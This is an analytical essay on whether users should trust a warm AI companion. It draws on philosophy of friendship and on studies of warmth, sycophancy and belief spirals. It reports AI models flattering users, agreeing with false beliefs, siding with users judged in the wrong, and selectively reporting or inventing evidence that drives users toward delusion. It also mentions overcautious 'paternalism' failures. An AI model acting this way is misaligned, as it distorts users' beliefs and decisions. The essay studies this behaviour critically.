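Goldberg's reply again appeals to value-reflecting reasons. Distrusting a truthful friend could damage the friendship, so Ana has a practical reason to re-examine the evidence against Maya and look for more. Her belief should still depend on the evidence. Soter (2025), in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, lists Crawford among the critics who stress honesty and knowing friends as they really are. Some of these critics find it inauthentic to think well of a friend because good friends are supposed to, rather than because of the friend's qualities.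 Mason, in *Epistemic Partialism and Taking Our Friends Seriously*, argues that friends owe it to each other to consider each other's views seriously, but may then reject them.

Soter thinks these critics risk missing how much people care what their friends think of them. In some studies, participants judged that a close friend should believe more optimistically than the evidence supported. Soter suggests that in such cases friends owe each other acceptance rather than belief. To accept something, in this sense, is to stop a contrary belief from guiding one's thoughts and actions as it normally would, much as an angry person can keep the anger out of her voice.

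In Soter's example, Mateo has good evidence that his friend Shelby cheated in an exam. He can't simply decide to believe that she didn't. But he can defend her to others, avoid concluding that she will cheat again, and stop himself from dwelling on her guilt. This takes effort, and he has to keep it up for as long as he believes that she cheated.

### Can doubting a companion wrong it?

Eric's, Sam's and Shelby's cases all concern what to believe about a friend, but most of what Maya told Ana isn't about Maya. Hinchman notes that a speaker has no right to feel slighted if her hearer doubts only the accuracy of her watch. Likewise, Maya has no right to feel slighted if Ana doubts her knowledge of drugs and asks a pharmacist about ibuprofen, and a sensible Maya would encourage her to ask. Ana can also doubt Maya's memory of what she said in March without doubting her honesty. If friendship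 demands partiality towards anything Maya said, it is mainly towards (d), because doubting (d) would mean doubting Maya's goodwill.

When Leo says (d), it is unclear that Ana's doubt could wrong anyone. Lott and Hasselberger argue that nobody can be friends with present AI systems, because friends care about each other's good for its own sake and an AI companion has no good of its own. On their view, it has no needs or interests that are independent of someone else's, so Leo has no good for Ana to care about. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems care about people.

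The roboticist Kate Darling and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker accept that robots don't care about us in return, but still think one-sided relationships with them can be valuable. Darling compares these relationships with keeping pets. On Lott and Hasselberger's account, the comparison has a weakness because a software application, unlike a dog, can't live well or badly.

If they are right, Ana's belief cannot benefit Leo the way Eric's might benefit Rebecca. Believing that Leo cares might comfort Ana, but her comfort wouldn't be evidence that Leo cares. Mason mentions David Enoch's comparison to someone who offers you money to believe something. The offer may give you a practical reason to try to form the belief, but it doesn't make the belief more likely to be true.

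Someone less certain that software has no interests might still want Ana to give Leo the benefit of the doubt. She could do this by being courteous, or by accepting (d) in Soter's sense and not dwelling on Leo's motives. But she should not accept the claim about ibuprofen in this way, because acceptance guides action as belief does, and she might take the tablet despite privately doubting the claim.

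Partiality also makes a friend's opinion less reliable on some subjects. If Stroud is right, Maya sees Ana's choices more favorably because they are friends. Her view that Ana was right to leave her job is then weaker evidence than the same view from a fair-minded stranger who knew the facts. But Maya has met the employer and can draw on more than Ana's account. Leo has only Ana's complaints to draw on, and if its training has taught it to imitate a loyal friend, it may well imitate the partiality too.

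## Do warmth and intimacy weaken users' monitoring?

Ana believes Leo more readily than she did six months ago, and its warmth may be part of the reason. Warmth here means the features of a system's language that lead users to see it as friendly and well-meaning. People who worry about warmth often run together three effects:

- users say that they trust the companion more;
- users check its answers less;
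- users get worse at telling its true answers from its false ones.

Users' monitoring weakens when they check less or become worse at spotting mistakes. Higher stated trust doesn't by itself show either, because someone can rate their trust in Leo 6 out of 7 and still look up every drug it mentions. Experiments so far suggest that warmth modestly raises stated trust, though not in every study, but they don't show that it reduces checking. In one experiment, people agreed with more of a warm chatbot's wrong answers, but they probably agreed with more of its right answers too. That looks more like a greater willingness to agree than a reduced ability to spot mistakes.

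Suppose 80% of a companion's answers are true, and a user accepts 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. About 92% of what she accepts is then true. If warmth raised the two acceptance rates to 97% and 60%, that share would fall to about 87%. Out of 100 answers, she would gain about six true beliefs, but her false beliefs would double from 6 to 12. How much she says she trusts the companion doesn't enter into this calculation. Whether the extra true beliefs are worth the extra false ones depends on what the answers are about.

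### Epistemic vigilance

In psychology, Dan Sperber and colleagues hold that people have a capacity close to monitoring, called epistemic vigilance, with which they check what others say for reasons to doubt it as they understand it. Their theory describes what people actually do, whereas philosophers who require monitoring are describing what a hearer ought to do.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, hypothesizes that language models bypass this process without deceiving anyone. A chatbot really is fluent and helpful, and it seems to want nothing for itself. But these qualities are much weaker evidence about a language model than about a person, because they take a person effort to produce and a model almost none. Magnus made a similar argument about an expert's style. Maynard calls such qualities "honest non-signals".

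Maynard also suggests that chatbots seem competent and trustworthy although they have nothing at stake, and that training them to be useful tends to make them sycophantic. Users may even rely on a chatbot to check its own answers, as one of the lawyers fined in 2023 did when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real. Maynard speculates that cognitively sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others.

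All of this is still a hypothesis. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, also argue that human-likeness will help hide chatbots' errors from students, but they collected no new data. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, takes the worry seriously but says there is limited direct evidence that human-likeness makes people more open to changing their beliefs.

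### Warmth and stated trust

The clearest evidence on stated trust comes from *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026). In one part of the study, 58 people, most of them young adults, talked to a chatbot instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence, each set independently. They tried all nine combinations and rated each on 7-point scales. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised trust by about 0.6 points, compared with about 2.3 points for competence.

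Nearly all of the gain in trust came between the minimal and medium levels of warmth. So people may have been penalizing a cold chatbot more than they were rewarding an affectionate one, and making an already friendly companion friendlier might add little trust. The ratings don't show whether anyone believed a particular false statement.

Another 57 people talked to chatbots that varied in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood what the user was feeling. Expressing sympathetic feelings of its own made the chatbot seem more human but did not change trust. If that holds for companions, Ana may feel closer to Leo when it says "that breaks my heart", but not trust it more.

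Hearing an AI's answers spoken also seems to make them more believable. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in text and speech. People who also heard the answers rated the information as more accurate. Having the system call itself "I" rather than "the system" raised accuracy ratings in only one context.

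Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested 1,530 more adults and again found that speech raised perceived accuracy. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system less than older people did and saw it as less human-like, but speech had much the same effect on them as on the other generations. Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 78, were more likely to check information about medicines and health disorders, while the youngest adults were more likely to check information about cooking.

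Not every study finds an effect. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 people a two-minute video of a first responder getting information about an emergency from a chatbot that used either human-like or machine-like language. They also varied what viewers learned about the chatbot's reliability. At each level of reliability, average trust in the two versions differed by no more than 0.04 points on a 7-point scale. But the viewers never chatted with it themselves, and they rated the "human-like" version as only slightly more human than the other. The study is good evidence that a few human touches don't make people trust a chatbot more when they watch a stranger use it in an emergency, but it is little evidence about the effect of six months with Leo.

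There are also different kinds of trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a human-like style raised "moral trust" in a chatbot, but only when the chatbot was not sycophantic. The style had no clear effect on "performance trust", which is trust in how well the chatbot does its job. So someone could come to think that Leo means well, as in (d), without coming to think that it knows more about ibuprofen.

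### Does stated trust change what people do?

Stated trust would still matter if it made people more likely to act on advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) compared stated trust with advice-taking. They asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them an answer supposedly from ChatGPT and let them change their minds. The advice came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time.

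People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice and, if anything, took it slightly less often. People who thought it intelligent took its advice considerably more often. These findings are correlational and the task was impersonal, but they suggest that seeing a companion as someone with feelings is separate from treating it as a good source of facts.

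However, participants who said they trusted ChatGPT on the countries task changed their answers more often. A rise in stated trust is therefore a reason to check whether behaviour has changed, but it doesn't prove that it has.

### Warmth and checking

Two experiments from 2026 recorded whether people looked at other sources. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave 57 people a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. One version was friendly, with emojis and jokes, and warned that some kinds of coffee could "mess up your cholesterol levels". The other used scientific language. Each version contained one false statement, and each answer came with two links to accurate information.

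Two-thirds of the participants did not click on anything. The friendly persona led people to load the source pages more often, counting repeat visits, but not to open more of the links. If friendliness made people careless, one would expect fewer visits. Among people with low health literacy, who find health information harder to understand and use, the pattern reversed, perhaps because the scientific persona confused them and they looked for help. The two personas did not differ in how often people agreed with the chatbot, how often they were right or how much they trusted it.

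This result does not establish that a friendly manner makes people check more. Four of the 57 participants loaded source pages more than 20 times each, and they could account for much of the difference. The personas also differed in formality, not only in warmth.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran a larger and cleaner test in *The Decision to Verify*. Their 199 participants answered six hard factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. The neutral chatbot generated the answers, and the warm one rewrote them in its own style, so the facts stayed the same. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!" and included emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. A browser extension recorded every page participants visited.

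Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but the estimate was imprecise, so warmth could still have a sizeable effect in either direction. Participants mostly followed a fixed habit, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to visit them. Participants knew that the extension was tracking them, and each page had a "Web Search" button beside the chatbot, so they had more encouragement to check than Ana has at midnight.

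Warmth could still matter because general trust is linked to checking. If months of friendly conversation raised someone's trust in chatbots generally, she might become one of the people who never check. An experiment with six questions could not detect this. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after the task, so their measure may partly reflect how the task went.

### Warmth and wrong answers

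Yazan and colleagues did find that when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (*p* = 0.03). They conclude that warmth increases overreliance.

When the chatbot was right, however, the odds of agreeing with it were also nearly twice as high with the warm version. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), but the estimate is almost the same size as the one for wrong answers, so it would be odd to treat only one of them as an effect. The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree whether or not the chatbot was right.

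In the earlier example, doubling the user's odds of accepting both true and false answers would raise her acceptance of true answers from 90% to about 95% and of false ones from 30% to about 46%. The share of accepted answers that are true would fall from 92% to 89%. Her ability to tell true answers from false ones need not have changed. Monitoring involves both noticing signs of a mistake and responding to them, and a user who is more inclined to agree may notice as many signs as before but respond to fewer of them.

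Even this finding comes from one experiment, which used questions the researchers chose because chatbots get them wrong. When the chatbots were wrong, participants who used the warm one were not significantly less accurate than those who used the neutral one, perhaps because some who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer chose another wrong option. Participants also rated the "neutral" chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7, so the study compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

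In the same experiment, people who said they were familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often. Monitoring by comparison depends on background knowledge, but feeling familiar with a topic evidently isn't enough. Half-remembered facts may make a plausible mistake look right. People who knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. This fits poorly with Maynard's speculation about sophisticated users, although knowing about chatbots isn't quite the same as being cognitively sophisticated.

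### Longer use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, whereas Ana has talked to Leo every night for six months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to her situation, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking versions expressed emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and gradually disclosed more about "themselves".

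People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions saw the chatbot as more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. But their self-reported reliance, which included acting on its advice and using its information, was only 2.7 points higher, and they did not rate it as more helpful. The topic of conversation made a larger difference to reliance, which was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed emotional and personal matters than among those who discussed politics. This gap widened over the month. Part of it is unsurprising, since advice about one's sister is easier to act on than a debate about government policy. Still, the gap suggests that what Ana talks to Leo about may affect her reliance more than how affectionate Leo is.

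In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot on five consecutive days about their relationships. The chatbot had a record of earlier sessions for one group, answers to a long questionnaire for another, and neither for the third. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and reported being more willing to take its advice. The information the chatbot had about them made no difference to how close they felt.

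On the last day, the researchers tested how uncritically participants accepted the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on picking out the plausible ones. Those with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. Those whose chatbot had a memory may have accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, as a good monitor should. But participants took this test only once, after five days of growing closeness, so it can't show whether the closeness lowered their standards.

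Users can also check what an AI says by asking another person, but they may become less inclined to do so. After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had before. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, in which users of a sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from AI as from friends and family. Feeling understood helped explain the change, but greater certainty did not. Ana might stop telling Maya about her problems without deciding that Leo is the better judge, and so lose someone who could have contradicted Leo.

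Time alone does not teach people how good a source is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students took advice from assistants that had been helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of both. Students who received feedback learned to adjust their reliance to how helpful the assistant had been, but the 144 students in a second experiment, who received no feedback, did not. Their stated opinions of the assistants partly reflected the difference in helpfulness, yet they kept following the bad advice. Ana seldom gets feedback on Leo's answers, so six months of conversation may have taught her very little about when to doubt it.

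Users do have some defences, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people sycophantic AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, though many would have expected it to push them apart. The results suggest that people allowed for the flattery on average but still reacted to it at the margin. This is some evidence that people are vigilant, at least towards an AI they have no relationship with.

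Studies of people who already use companions have mostly measured outcomes other than monitoring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 Character.AI users for about a year to study their well-being. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 companion users talked once a week for four weeks to a generic bot supplied by the researchers, not to their own companions. To find out whether intimacy weakens monitoring, researchers would have to give long-term users a mix of true and false answers, some from their own companion and some from an unfamiliar chatbot, and record which ones they checked and believed.

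### Lies between people who are close

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in couples. In 1986 Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed that closeness can make people worse at detecting a partner's lies:

1. As a relationship develops, each partner becomes more confident of being able to tell when the other is lying.
2. This confidence makes them more inclined to presume that the other is telling the truth, which psychologists call truth bias.
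3. Truth bias makes them miss more lies.

Later work by McCornack and Timothy Levine with dating couples broadly supported this model. Truth bias isn't limited to couples, since the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review also believed most of what strangers told them. Being a trusting person doesn't seem to affect accuracy. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes research in which generally more trusting people were more likely to believe what they heard but no better at spotting lies.

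Someone can believe more lies without becoming less accurate overall, as an invented example shows. Suppose a stranger believes 61% of a man's true statements and 53% of his lies, while his wife believes 80% and 72%. If half of his statements are false, both judge 54% of them correctly. If 95% are true, she judges about 77% correctly and the stranger only 60%. Her truth bias, or tendency to believe him, makes her more accurate than the stranger as long as her husband is mostly honest.

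The warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment seems to have had a similar effect, making people believe more of what it said whether or not it was true. The comparison with couples is imperfect, because Leo's false statements are mostly errors, not lies. But Ana is probably less able than the wife to learn from experience. Over the years, a wife may find out about some of her husband's lies and remember how he behaved when he told them. Leo can sound exactly the same when it is wrong about ibuprofen as when it is right, and Ana may never find out which it was. If closeness has made her confident that she would notice a mistake, she has little reason for that confidence, and how much it harms her depends on how often Leo is wrong.

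## Are warm companions less accurate, and what is their agreement worth?

Warmth could also make a companion wrong more often. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to keep a friendship pleasant, and language models learn from what people write. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher therefore predicted in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) that training a model to sound warmer would make it less accurate, especially when the right answer contradicts the user.

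### Training models to sound warmer

The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation, and told it to keep the facts and meaning the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b) on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

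Each model answered four sets of questions before and after this training. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MedQA tests medical knowledge, and Disinfo tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. Disinfo has 125 questions, and the researchers took 500 from each of the others. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the set. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After allowing for differences between models and sets, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated the average rise at 7.43 points.

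The Oxford Internet Institute's public summary of the research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models describe this claim as a hoax, but a warm model might respond that it is fascinating that coughing can sometimes bring relief.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, or a wrong guess such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Wrong guesses also increased the original models' errors, but they affected the warm models more.

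| What the user added to the question | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Expressions of closeness, happiness or anger did not significantly change the gap. On this evidence, Ana calling Leo her closest friend would not make it less accurate, but her being sad might.

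According to the paper's abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. The main text doesn't show how this range was calculated, and the average increase for plain questions was smaller. The range probably describes the worst combinations of model and message, since the average increase was only about 12 points even when users expressed both an emotion and a false belief. An average increase of 7 to 12 points summarizes the results better.

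### Is warmth the cause?

Further training can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

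Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a weaker and less consistent effect. It could still lower accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief. This matters for companions because a persona is often an instruction of this kind.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that warmth is not the root cause of the declines. To separate the effect of the warm rewriting from that of the conversations themselves, they trained models on ChatGPT's original replies as a neutral control. This reduced accuracy about as much as warm training did. Llama-8B lost 9 points on TruthfulQA in both cases, and Qwen3-8B lost 9 points with neutral replies and 6 with warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between the long, casual conversations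 used for training and the short factual tests.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Shi and colleagues used small models and about ten times as many conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on their three largest models. Small models seem to lose knowledge more easily in further training, as Llama-8b did. Training of any kind may therefore explain much of the loss in small models, while warmth may matter more in larger ones. A neutral control on large models would test this.

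Shi and colleagues also found evidence that developers can train warmth and accuracy together. They trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Even when every reply was warm, scores on TruthfulQA and MedQA changed by no more than 2 points. But the warm models lost 9 to 23 points on a test of honesty that measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says. Matching the tone to the subject, for example by being professional about medicine and warm only in emotional support, reduced this loss in two models and turned it into a 20-point gain in the third. These gains may not carry over to questions unlike the training examples.

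Every model in the study was still sycophantic after this training, siding with the user more than 90% of the time on a test in which users stated their own views. Adding emotion to the test questions made the models slightly less sycophantic but usually made their medical reasoning worse. Llama-8B's accuracy, before any extra training, fell from 43% to 29% when emotion was added, partly because it sometimes sent distressed users to crisis services without answering their question.

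### Newer models

The five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained all date from 2024. Tests of newer models have mostly measured sycophancy without varying warmth. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. Their failure rates on sycophancy ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight but led to what *FIGS* calls a "paternalism trap". Failures on a second measure rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.

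Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini by having a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. Its accuracy was 60% with no special instructions, 82% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement, and 9% when they told it to put agreement first. So instructions can greatly affect how accurate a current model is when a user argues for a wrong answer, and a companion's maker chooses the instructions.

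A claim of friendship can also be used to pressure a model. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) argued that friends must trust each other, and got some models from 2025 to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some models from February 2026 held out longer against this pressure, but not always. These were deliberate attempts to make a model give in, so the results don't conflict with the finding that a passing expression of closeness made no significant difference.

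### How preference training produces sycophancy

Companions learn partly from people's choices between pairs of replies. Suppose a user is mistaken, and one reply agrees with her while the other corrects her. Suppose also that 30% of raters know the subject and choose the correction. The other 70% can't tell which reply is right, and 80% of them choose the one that agrees with her. That reply then wins 56% of the comparisons.

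Even when only a small majority of raters prefer the agreeing reply, training on their choices can produce a strong tendency to agree, because the model that predicts people's preferences learns to score that reply higher every time. The same process rewards accuracy when most raters recognise the right answer. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on subjects where raters, like users, can't easily spot a mistake.

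The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes evidence of this from Sharma and colleagues. In the preference data they examined, replies that matched the user's stated view often received higher ratings, and training a model to get higher ratings could make it less truthful.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Its standard tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

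A company may also have a strategic reason to make its model agree with users. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyse a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is on their subject. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best to shift some answers towards what users already believe. If users check all answers equally often, it does best to exaggerate in the other direction.

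This result is theoretical, but it applies to the monitoring Ana depends on most, which is comparing what Leo tells her with what she already believes. A company could make Leo seem more reliable to her by making sure Leo seldom contradicts those beliefs.

### What sycophancy does to users

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports how often 11 leading models approved of what users had done. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, lawbreaking and other harmful behaviour.

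In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Afterwards, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The comparison chatbot criticized what users had done, so some of the difference may come from that criticism rather than from the sycophantic chatbot's agreement.

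A separate experiment varied both the chatbot's style and its verdict. A warm, human-like style did not change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. A cool, neutral chatbot that sides with Ana could therefore affect her judgement as much as an affectionate one. Some participants called the sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "honest", which suggests that they mistook agreement for an independent opinion.

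Other studies have found that sycophancy affects confidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. In the three-week experiment described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, sycophantic conversations felt good at the time but did not make people more intellectually humble.

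Naveed and Fain found less effect on opinions. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds, though people were more likely to lose confidence with the accuracy-first version than with the unmodified one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest effects. Participants also rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, which shows why a company that goes by user satisfaction might prefer a less accurate model.

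### What a companion's agreement is worth

Suppose Ana is 60% confident that she was right to leave her job, and Leo agrees. How much her confidence should rise depends on how often Leo agrees with true beliefs and how often it agrees with false ones.

If Leo agrees with 95% of true beliefs and 30% of false ones, its agreement is about 3.2 times as likely if Ana is right as if she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, her odds of being right rise from 1.5:1 to about 4.75:1, so her confidence should rise from 60% to about 83%. When users stated a false belief, the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models. If warmth raises Leo's agreement with false beliefs by the same amount, to 41%, Ana's confidence should rise only to about 78%. If we replace the 41% with the 51% from the Reddit posts, it should rise only to about 74%.

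Leo may repeat its verdict on five evenings. If Ana treated each repetition as new, independent evidence, she would multiply her odds by the same ratio five times. With the 41% figure, she would reach 99%. But Leo bases all five verdicts on her own account, and its software may give it a record of what it said before. If the later verdicts simply repeat the first, they add no evidence, and she should stay at 78%.

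| Share of false beliefs Leo agrees with | Confidence after Leo agrees | After five agreements, wrongly counted as independent | After Leo disagrees once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.8% | 10% |
| 41% | 78% | 99% | 11% |
| 51% | 74% | 97% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Every row assumes that Ana starts out 60% confident in her belief and that Leo agrees with 95% of true beliefs. In the last row, Leo agrees equally often whether she is right or wrong, so neither its agreement nor its disagreement is evidence. In the other rows, its disagreement is much stronger evidence than its agreement. Leo seldom contradicts her when she is right, so a contradiction gives her a strong reason to reconsider.

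These figures are illustrative, and the rates would vary with the subject. Ana also can't work out Leo's rates from how often it agrees with her. If she is usually right, an accurate companion and a sycophantic one would both agree with her most of the time.

### How beliefs can spiral

Some people have become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project. One involved Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. To test whether such confidence requires careless thinking, Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who always updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

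The user wants to know which of two claims is true and starts at 50% for each. Each round of conversation goes as follows:

1. She says which claim she favours, choosing each claim with a probability equal to her confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply reports one at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the claim she favoured, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
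4. She updates her confidence.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. At first they assumed that the user believed the chatbot was impartial. The user almost never became that sure when the chatbot really was impartial. It happened significantly more often when even 10% of the replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that invented evidence at random did less harm, because its inventions did not follow the user's opinion.

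Requiring the chatbot to report only true evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. In Ana's case, Leo could mention only people who were happier after leaving their jobs.

The researchers also let the user know how a sycophantic chatbot works, but not how sycophantic this one was. She then did much better, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still became sure of the falsehood more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, she noticed the pattern and discounted the replies. Selectively chosen facts misled her more than made-up ones, probably because they left fewer signs of sycophancy.

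By Bayes' rule, however, the informed user's risk is small. If her assumptions are correct and she starts at even odds, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The uninformed user is "ideal" only in how she updates, and she runs a much greater risk because she starts from a false assumption. Real people may do worse than either. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but continued to spiral.

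The model also leaves out most of what protects people, since its user talks to nobody else, checks nothing and spends 100 rounds on one question. Ana might learn more about her decision from one conversation with Maya, who has met her employer. Chandra and colleagues show how sycophancy can mislead a careful reasoner, but they don't estimate how often it does.

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model. In it, a user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot gives her examples of what she would see if it were true. She takes these examples as a fair sample of the world. They prove that, averaged over many such users, confidence in each hypothesis stays exactly where it started, but individual users become more and more certain. For example, if 100 users start out 60% confident in a claim, about 60 will eventually be nearly certain that it is true and 40 that it is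 false, whether or not it is true.

They tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and then saw two more sequences from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. With the unmodified chatbot, 5.9% found the rule and average confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. When the chatbot showed random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 57 points. The unmodified chatbot misled people even though none of its examples were false. The puzzle was brief and participants had little at stake, so the result is weak evidence about beliefs people care about.

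*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which sycophantic feedback amplifies a user's starting belief once the sycophancy passes a critical threshold. A modest increase in sycophancy could therefore have a large effect. However, the model treats the AI as a simple linear function, which real language models are not.

Tests of actual chatbots suggest the risk remains. *DelusionEval* (2026) built its tests from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that contemporary chatbots still showed behaviours typical of such spirals. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one rater noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's false claims, but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them. A user who wants agreement may remember that statement and forget the correction.

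### Lower accuracy and weaker monitoring together

A warm companion could make more mistakes, and its user could also accept more of them. In the earlier example, 80% of a companion's answers were true, and its user accepted 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, so about 92% of the answers she accepted were true. If warmth lowers the companion's accuracy by 7.43 percentage points, to about 73%, and she accepts true and false answers at the same rates as before, that share falls to about 89%.

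If warmth also raises her acceptance rates to 97% for true answers and 60% for false ones, the share of her beliefs that are true falls to about 81%. Out of 100 answers, she would then form about 70 true beliefs instead of 72, and 16 false ones instead of 6. Those acceptance rates are invented. With the smaller changes that Yazan and colleagues' experiment suggests, the share would be between 84% and 85%.

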